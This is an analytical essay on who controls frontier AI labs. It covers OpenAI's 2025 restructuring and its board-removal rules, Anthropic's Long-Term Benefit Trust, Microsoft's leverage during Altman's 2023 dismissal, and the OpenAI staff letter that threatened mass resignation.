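Legally, the directors were acting for the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". But an attorney general can do little to help directors keep a workforce from leaving over a weekend.

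OpenAI's directors might not have succeeded even with shareholders behind them, because shareholders who wanted a return might never have elected people willing to dismiss Altman while ChatGPT was succeeding.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with only charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, after news reports of a coming change. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and hired a financial adviser to examine the deal.

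The threat of a takeover, as well as their pressure, gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in control. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025, while Musk was trying to buy the company, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defence. A right to choose the directors protects both the mission and the current management from a hostile buyer.

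Under the final arrangement, the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's role | Managed the business directly | Appoints the directors who oversee the business |
| Priority of the mission | Came before profit in all decisions | Comes before profit in safety and security decisions; directors balance it with other interests elsewhere |
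| Who can remove the directors in charge | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | The Foundation or, within limits, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's shareholders |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | A reported 2% or so, plus all profits above the cap | 26% at the time of the restructuring, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right beyond the Foundation's other powers |

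The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company and, with limited exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes on directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms.

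The Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Any later share issue would reduce the Foundation's percentage unless it bought more. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

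Almost the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also became directors of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and must receive the information its directors get, but he has no vote. According to the OpenAI Foundation, two executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026.

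The attorneys general required that, within a year, the Foundation have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers OpenAI's directors had considered for a board seat in 2023 before their search stalled. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

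Kolter's committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, OpenAI Group's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Blocking a release could therefore bring the committee into conflict with Altman, whom it cannot dismiss.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A dismissal might fall under this rule if the directors thought the chief executive was releasing dangerous models. If they dismissed him for lying about his investments, they would probably have to balance several interests, as PBC directors ordinarily do. This gives a board a legal reason to describe a dispute as a safety matter. The directors did not publicly describe their dispute that way in 2023.

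The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. This requirement does not cover dismissing a chief executive or replacing a director. Delaware asks for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a mass replacement of the board. OpenAI's executives must also meet California's attorney general at least quarterly if he wishes, so the state should know much more about OpenAI before another crisis than it could have learned from the 2023 board's short statement.

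### Musk's attempt to undo it

Musk wanted a court to go further than the attorneys general had. His lawsuit included a claim of breach of charitable trust, which occurs when people who receive property for a charitable purpose use it for something else. The claim was that OpenAI's leaders had wrongly used donations to a charity to build a profitable business. His lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

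In April 2026 Musk said he would also ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive. Perlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* that OpenAI objected to the late change because it raised many new issues just weeks before the trial. Removal by a judge's order would have been very unusual, since none of the earlier founders lost their jobs that way.

Schizer testified that OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice in several important ways. He had been asked to assume Musk's version of the facts, so his opinion was only as reliable as that version. The jury found for Altman in May 2026, so he kept his job and the Foundation kept the powers it had received in the restructuring.

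### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began as a company with shareholders and later gave a trust power over its board. In 2023 it created Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The trustees could elect one of the five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Investors therefore had several years before the trust could choose a majority of the board.

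By November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed to go public, the trust's stock has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's stock has no expiry date, unlike the founders' special share.

The trust has five seats, and one was vacant in late October. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the trust consists mostly of people who are not on the board it chooses. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, as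 a director.

The trustees' main power over Anthropic is to choose directors. They can also advise, but the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Unlike the directors of OpenAI Group, the directors they choose have the ordinary PBC duty even on safety matters.

Shareholders can take away the trust's power with a large enough majority, and Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees could do so together. The filing creates Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which carries a vote only on certain matters. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several groups have to agree.

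### Who could remove Altman or Amodei today

OpenAI made Altman harder to dismiss in October 2025. Its new bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to an analysis that Schizer prepared for Musk's side, summarised in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026). In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

votes needed = 2/3 × number of nonemployee directors, rounded up

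At the time of the trial, OpenAI Group had six nonemployee directors with votes, so four, or two-thirds, could dismiss Altman and three could block his dismissal. Drecksler's claim that two could block it is right only if the rule requires more than two-thirds. If nobody has left since Vélez and Vince joined, there are now eight such directors, so dismissal takes six votes and three directors can still block it.

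The Foundation's board could get around this rule. It would now have eleven members: the eight nonemployee directors of OpenAI Group, plus Altman, Kolter and Christiano. Suppose the eight split five to three in favour of dismissing Altman. The motion would fail at OpenAI Group, where it needs six votes. The same five could then take the matter to the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano can vote. If both agreed, the five would have seven of the eleven votes. They could replace the three directors who supported Altman, and the new board could dismiss him.

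Even a four-four split among the eight would be enough, since four directors plus Kolter and Christiano make six of the eleven. This assumes that the Foundation still decides by simple majority. The two-thirds rule may therefore only delay a determined Foundation board, but the delay would help Altman because his supporters could use the days between the two votes to organise the staff. The 2023 directors tried to prevent this by acting without warning.

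If Altman were removed, OpenAI Group's directors could reinstate him, and the Foundation could replace them if they refused. Other shareholders can remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on October 2025 shareholdings, if the Foundation opposed a removal, they would need Microsoft's 27% plus about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors. They could not choose the replacements, because only the Foundation appoints directors.

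Removing Dario Amodei from Anthropic looks simpler. Under Delaware's default rules, four votes on a seven-member board are enough, and the trust chooses four directors, who could together dismiss him without the other three. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and the new board could vote again. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the board, but she has only one vote.

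The founders could use their 50.1% share to keep Amodei on the board, but not to reinstate him as chief executive, because it carries no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects. To reverse the dismissal, they would have to persuade the trustees or gather enough support to override the trust. Employees hold special stock that counts toward an override, so a staff revolt at Anthropic could include a formal vote as well as a threat to resign.

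Formally, OpenAI's chief executive is better protected against his board than Anthropic's chief executive is against his, although Anthropic's founders hold far more of their company's votes. One would expect the opposite from the older cases. Whether OpenAI's chief executive is better protected in practice depends on how independent the trust's four directors are, because they might be reluctant to act against a founder whom the other six directors supported.

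Some labs have no nonprofit or trust between their owners and their chief executive. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive. A revolt by his staff would hurt Alphabet, but Alphabet would still have its other businesses. By contrast, the directors of xAI's parent, SpaceX, cannot dismiss Musk, who founded xAI. A board dispute like OpenAI's is unlikely at either lab, but neither has a nonprofit or trust that could stop a dangerous decision by the people in charge.

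### Whether the structures would hold in a crisis

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the two state attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. California's memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier plan to confine the nonprofit mainly to making grants.

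The notice period gives California 21 days to examine a change to the Foundation's right to appoint the board, so directors under pressure could not lawfully give up that right over a weekend. They could still resign and let their opponents help choose the next directors, which is roughly what happened in 2023.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since the 2023 board imposed a decision that the company's staff and investors hated, if only for five days. His criticism is more convincing about the present board, because all the Foundation's directors except Kolter and Christiano would be supervising themselves. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but the company's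 chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

Their finances have changed too. A crisis that halved OpenAI's value from its October 2025 level of $500 billion would cost the Foundation about $65 billion, more than twice what it has promised to spend on health research and protection against AI's risks. In 2023, one director reportedly argued that destroying the company could serve the mission. Doing so now would also destroy most of the Foundation's money. Aprill worries that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

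Anthropic's trust avoids some of this conflict because the trustees have no financial interest in the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He also found nothing in the filing that clearly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees might then learn of a dispute only after the release, when dismissing the chief executive would be a punishment that came too late to prevent harm.

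Verfassungsblog takes the 2023 crisis as proof that corporate structures can do little to restrain the profit motive, and says that pressure from Microsoft forced the board out. This account omits the directors' own mistakes and the staff's threat to leave, which was at least as important as Microsoft's pressure. Still, most of the directors lost their seats the last time the board made serious use of its powers, and the people now in charge at OpenAI have since agreed to a rule that makes dismissing Altman harder. They are more likely to leave their powers unused than to lose them in another public fight.

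## Compute suppliers as investors

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 and no vote on its members. Yet four days after the directors dismissed Altman, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask which new directors they would accept. Microsoft had this influence because of the contracts it had signed with OpenAI since 2019, and because it could hire OpenAI's staff and give them the computing power they needed for their work.

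### What Microsoft held in 2023

In its early years OpenAI could choose among cloud companies. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon's cloud, paying $10 million for $50 million of computing. It then moved to Microsoft, which offered to donate $50 million of computing. When Microsoft's executives balked at the cost of a project to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2, OpenAI took the work to Google. GeekWire reconstructed this history from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

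In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for a commercial licence to its technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of about $13 billion.

By then OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft and run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's licence was exclusive, although OpenAI kept the same rights and the licence did not cover AGI. These terms appear in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

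Microsoft also had approval rights over what an OpenAI memo from 2019 called "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed the approval of limited partners, the outside investors, who had together contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85%:

total contributions = $1 billion / 0.85 ≈ $1.18 billion

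The other partners had therefore contributed only about $180 million. Even if they had all backed a merger, they would have fallen far short of half without Microsoft, which could give the required approval alone. Under the same rule, they could have ended Microsoft's veto only by contributing more than Microsoft, which after January 2023 meant more than $13 billion.

The decisions GeekWire lists do not include choosing a chief executive, so Microsoft could not use these rights to stop Altman's dismissal. The rights could have mattered to the directors' talks with Anthropic that weekend, since Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger.

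Microsoft once had a more direct way to influence the board. According to the CMA, the 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director of the OpenAI nonprofit. It never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right. A Microsoft director would not have saved Altman, because four signatures would still have been enough to remove him. But the unused right makes Nadella's complaint that nobody consulted Microsoft a little less sympathetic.

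Microsoft had also used the ordinary leverage of an investor whose further funding is not guaranteed. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. In her notes from that year, Murati described this as the most-cited goal inside the company.

### From Friday's statement to Tuesday's texts

Microsoft at first publicly accepted the board's decision. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), posted on the Friday of the dismissal, Nadella said the company remained committed to "Mira and the team". He added that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need", signaling to customers that its products did not depend on who ran OpenAI.

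On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8.25 that evening, Microsoft had prepared the legal papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and was ready to file them when the Washington state office opened on Monday. RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the message.

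Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. The money would have matched the employees' pay and replaced their unvested OpenAI shares. It was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

When Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night, he also said Microsoft looked forward to working with Shear. He later testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing".

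By Monday Nadella was asking for changes to the board's conduct, telling Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He would not say whether Altman was already a Microsoft employee, which left Altman free to return to OpenAI. Early on Tuesday Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

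Altman and the Microsoft executives spent much of Tuesday discussing possible directors. The court first released their messages with the names blacked out, but GeekWire published many of the names during the trial. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board months later.

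Nadella said in court that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, and the messages show that Smith had doubts about Summers, who became a director anyway. But the directors were negotiating with Altman, who needed Microsoft's support and was asking what it would accept. A candidate whom Microsoft firmly opposed might never have reached the directors, so in practice they had less freedom to ignore its views than Nadella implied.

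Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to ensure "that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This is a sensible concern for an investor, but the nonprofit's directors were supposed to protect its mission, and Microsoft was vetting candidates partly for their links to Amazon and Google.

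The CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It found that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and mostly dealt with Altman and other OpenAI executives, but thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Both findings fit the messages, since Microsoft offered Altman and the staff another place to work but did not start the revolt.

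Microsoft gained little formal power from the settlement. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that Microsoft had wanted a board seat and would not get one. In December 2023 it obtained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

### Why Microsoft could hold out longer than the board

In a negotiation, the side that loses less if the talks fail can afford to wait. Without a way to hire the staff, Microsoft would have lost most of its investment if OpenAI collapsed. The offer changed the calculation:

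Microsoft's loss if talks fail = value of OpenAI intact − (value of the rebuilt team − cost of hiring it)

A memo that Smith sent to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. If the talks had failed and a rebuilt team had been worth just as much to Microsoft, the company would have lost the $25 billion it spent on hiring instead of $92 billion. If the new team had been worth half as much, the loss would have been $71 billion. Hiring made sense as long as the team was worth more than $25 billion, or about 27% of the projected return. The projection was very uncertain, and Nadella said the return could just as easily have been zero. It was also only one measure of what OpenAI was worth to Microsoft. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had written in 2019 that the real money would come from Azure.

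Other rich companies, such as Google or Amazon, could have offered OpenAI's researchers jobs and computers. Microsoft's main advantage over them as a new employer was its licence, which meant it could let the researchers continue with much of the technology they had already built.

The directors could not replace the staff or the computers. OpenAI had to run its services on Azure, and even if the contract had allowed another supplier, none could have provided enough machines within days. At least one director was reportedly willing to let the company collapse, which made that director hard to threaten. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that OpenAI's collapse would no longer stop the work. The same people would have carried on at an ordinary for-profit company, where no nonprofit could restrain them. For a director worried about safety, this was probably worse than having Altman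 back.

None of the published messages contains a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing, and Nadella publicly promised to keep supporting the company. But the CMA found that control of computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". Most of its examples are redacted, and the rest concern business dealings, such as OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds. Computing seems to have mattered in the dispute over Altman because Microsoft could offer it to the people it hired. Under the leverage reading, a supplier could also defeat a board by stopping a lab's work, but nobody tried this in 2023.

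Microsoft was also vulnerable. Nadella testified that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by investing, because it could not build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. In a 2022 email, he worried that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had outgrown IBM, its early partner in personal computers. Microsoft's lawyers were setting up a company on a Saturday because, if the researchers had gone to Google, Microsoft would have held a licence to models that hardly anyone was left to improve.

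### Microsoft compared with Benchmark and SoftBank

Investors also decided the outcome at Uber and WeWork, but with different means.

| | Benchmark at Uber, 2017 | SoftBank at WeWork, 2019 | Microsoft at OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20%, and about 40% with its allies | Fewer than Neumann's majority | None on the nonprofit's directors |
| Main source of pressure | Votes, publicity and later a lawsuit | Cash that WeWork urgently needed | Jobs, computers and a licence |
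| Could it continue the business elsewhere? | No | No | Largely, if the staff came |
| What it wanted | The founder's departure | The founder's departure | The founder's return, or his team |

Other investors had influenced companies through funding before Microsoft did so at OpenAI. SoftBank controlled WeWork's next round of cash, which was a cruder form of the pressure that a revenue target put on Altman's staff in 2022. Approval rights over mergers and restructurings are also common, and the CMA describes Microsoft's formal rights under the 2023 agreements as typical protections for a financial investor. In these respects, the OpenAI crisis fits the pattern of an ordinary founder ouster.

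Unlike investors in earlier founder ousters, Microsoft might have been able to carry on OpenAI's work without OpenAI. SoftBank could not have moved WeWork's business to another company by hiring its managers, because the business consisted largely of leases on particular buildings. An AI lab's most important assets are its researchers, its models and its computers. Microsoft already owned the computers and had rights to the models.

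A compute partner's offer to hire a lab's staff is better suited to saving a chief executive than to removing one, because it puts pressure on the board only if the staff want to leave. A partner that wanted to remove an admired chief executive would have to use money or the compute supply instead, as Benchmark and SoftBank used votes and cash.

### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

OpenAI has since found other suppliers. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to give up most of its exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, the chance to provide it before OpenAI could go elsewhere. This let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

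Microsoft still had to approve the restructuring of October 2025. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the restructuring. OpenAI was also under time pressure, because a financing led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft ended up with its 27% stake and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and in exchange gave up the right of first refusal. It is hard to tell how much of this Microsoft owed to its veto, since it already had a large claim on OpenAI's profits. But Microsoft clearly had more power over a change in OpenAI's structure than over a dismissal.

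Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use large quantities of Amazon's Trainium chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft complained about the arrangement but took no legal action. OpenAI already had a deal to run services on Google's cloud.

In April 2026 the two companies amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) set out the new terms, which the table compares with those of 2023.

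| | November 2023 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | A reported 49% of the for-profit company, with capped returns | 27% when the October 2025 restructuring closed, with no cap |
| Licence | Exclusive, except for AGI | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft only | Any provider, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Shared revenue | Each company paid the other | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total |

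Heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, and GeekWire cites a report that total payments are capped at $38 billion.

OpenAI now spreads its computing contracts fairly widely among suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion in OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle (41%) and $250 billion with Microsoft (34%). The total uses the contracts' face values, some of which are only upper limits, and the cancellation terms for most of the contracts are not public. Even so, this is a large change from 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier.

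The CMA opened its case in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. British law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to sway a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019, while OpenAI at first denied even that. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence but did not control OpenAI. The decision relied particularly on OpenAI's new suppliers and investors, so it suggests that Microsoft's hold had weakened since Altman's return but does not prove that Microsoft lacked control when he returned.

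### Anthropic's dependence on several suppliers

Anthropic has never relied on a single company as heavily as OpenAI did, but its suppliers are also its investors. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These shares generally carry no votes while Amazon and Google hold them, though they usually gain votes if an unrelated buyer acquires them. The two companies therefore cannot use their shares to choose Anthropic's directors or reinstate a chief executive whom the board has dismissed.

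Their commercial ties are much stronger. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, and must pay whether or not it uses the computers. It can escape these minimums mainly if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, also reports that $69.8 billion of all Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the amount due.

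Some suppliers also lend Anthropic money. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, at 9% interest instead of cash for chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Customers who bought through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, which collect the money and pass it on after taking a fee, supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its filing, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

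A staff revolt at Anthropic could therefore quickly become a financial crisis. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing while its revenue fell, and some of Google's money might not arrive. A board would have to consider this before dismissing Amodei, even if no supplier spoke up for him. Anthropic does have large cash reserves. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion in its flotation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

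Amazon also depends on Anthropic, whose $110 billion commitment makes up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. If Amazon withheld computing capacity to influence a dispute over Anthropic's leadership, it might breach the contract and release Anthropic from that commitment.

The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investments then totaled more than $20 billion and gave the cloud companies certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could affect access to computing and engineering talent, the two things OpenAI's directors could not replace in 2023. The staff did not judge whether anyone broke the law, and the report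 predates most of the contracts described above.

### Whether several suppliers weaken each one's hold

Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to stop a lab's work. If Microsoft refused to serve OpenAI today, about a third of OpenAI's contracted computing by value would be at risk, instead of nearly all of it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that having more providers gave the company "resilience".

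But contracts for future computers are little help in a crisis that lasts five days. Suppliers still have to build much of the promised capacity, and software written for one company's chips may need substantial changes to run on another's. A lab that lost a large supplier without warning would have to cut back its research or services for some time.

Having more suppliers also does little to prevent one from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, as Microsoft did. It may make such a move easier, because researchers who want to leave can now choose among several companies that have computers and know their work. Competition among those companies might, however, split a team that Microsoft could have kept together. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it can still offer the researchers a chance to continue working with it.

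The price of such an offer has probably risen well above $25 billion, since OpenAI's employees now hold shares in a company that investors valued at $500 billion in October 2025. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion at that valuation, and it would lose much of its value if Microsoft hired away OpenAI's researchers. Amazon and Google have similar reasons not to hire away Anthropic's. In another crisis, a supplier with a large stake would therefore have good reason to press for a settlement first and hire the staff only if the lab seemed likely to lose them anyway.

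## Employees who can leave together

Microsoft's job offer put pressure on OpenAI's directors only because the staff seemed ready to accept it. A frontier lab depends on a few hundred people whom competitors would gladly hire, which may give those people power over the board that employees at Apple and Uber never had.

Dividing each company's value by its number of employees gives a crude measure of how much its owners lose when staff leave. In November 2023 investors were about to buy OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, or roughly $112 million for each of its 770 or so employees. Jobs's 11.3% of Apple was worth about $120 million in 1985, which implies a value of about $1.1 billion for the company. Apple had between 4,000 and 5,000 employees, so its value per employee was below $300,000, or below $1 million in 2023 prices. The comparison exaggerates the difference,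 since much of OpenAI's value lay in its models and its access to Microsoft's computers, but the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in what owners lose.

### The letter of 20 November 2023

OpenAI's employees sent their letter to the board on Monday, hours after the directors chose Shear instead of bringing Altman back. They said they might resign and join Microsoft's new subsidiary "imminently, unless all current board members resign". They also wanted Altman and Brockman back and two new lead independent directors, and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, the former congressman who had left the board that year. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the passage.

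The number of signatures rose quickly. WIRED reported 490 in a story that Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* excerpts. The Decoder (2023) relayed two later totals that employees had posted, about 650 and then 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

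Gulf News' *Reports said as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed* singled out two signatories, Murati and Sutskever. The board had chosen Murati to replace Altman, so her signature made it hard for the directors to claim that anyone in senior management accepted his dismissal. Sutskever's signature may have mattered more to the researchers, because he knew the board's reasons and no longer stood by the decision.

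Sutskever had worked with OpenAI's employees since its founding, yet he testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. If he misjudged them this badly, the three outside directors had little chance of judging them better.

The employees did not get everything they asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not return.

### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and Salesforce was recruiting them too. Fortune (2023) reported that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. He extended the offer to employees on American work visas, who usually have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after leaving a job.

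OpenAI had also lost a group of people before. Just after the crisis, Fortune (2023) noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei had left in December 2020 and later founded Anthropic, and warned that some of OpenAI's best staff might do the same.

California's courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements, which made it easy for employees to leave. But the same rule applied to Apple in 1985 and Uber in 2017, so it can't explain why OpenAI's staff behaved differently.

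The employees had money at risk too. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors at a set price. It was due to close in early December, and the investors had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead without Altman back at OpenAI".

The employees who threatened to leave wanted Altman's return more than they wanted jobs at Microsoft, because only his return was likely to save the planned sale of their shares to Thrive. But if the directors refused to bring him back, the sale was probably lost anyway, which made staying at OpenAI much less attractive. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after Altman returned.

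### One employee's choice

A simple example shows what Microsoft's offer changed. Take an employee with a salary of $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years, or $800,000 a year in all. These amounts come from a summary of Business Insider's reporting on Best of AI. The other numbers are invented. Suppose the employee could earn $400,000 a year in an ordinary job elsewhere, and would have to take that job if OpenAI collapsed:

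expected pay from staying = $800,000 − (chance of collapse × $400,000)

Without a matching offer, an employee who leaves has to take the ordinary job at $400,000. Staying pays more unless collapse is certain, so an employee who cares only about money stays, and the board can ignore any threat to resign.

Now suppose Microsoft offers to match the employee's pay, but only to people who come now. Its promise was verbal, and some of the staff reportedly doubted it, so the employee values the offer at $700,000. The employee should leave if:

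chance of collapse > (current pay − new offer) / (current pay − ordinary job)

The right-hand side is $100,000 / $400,000, or 25%. Without the offer it was 100%.

Signatures can cascade because the chance of collapse depends on what everyone else does. Suppose this employee estimates that chance roughly from the share of colleagues who have signed. The employee holds back when a fifth have signed but signs once a third have, and the extra name may persuade a colleague who was waiting for slightly more. The process needs some people who will sign first for reasons other than money. It also works better if everyone can see the count, which OpenAI's employees were posting online.

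Signing the letter was easier than leaving, because it said only that employees "may choose to resign" and so didn't commit anyone to doing so. The main risk was that the board would win and punish the signers, but this risk fell as more people signed, since the board could not dismiss the whole company. Not signing became riskier, because if Altman returned, he could easily find out who the few holdouts were. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

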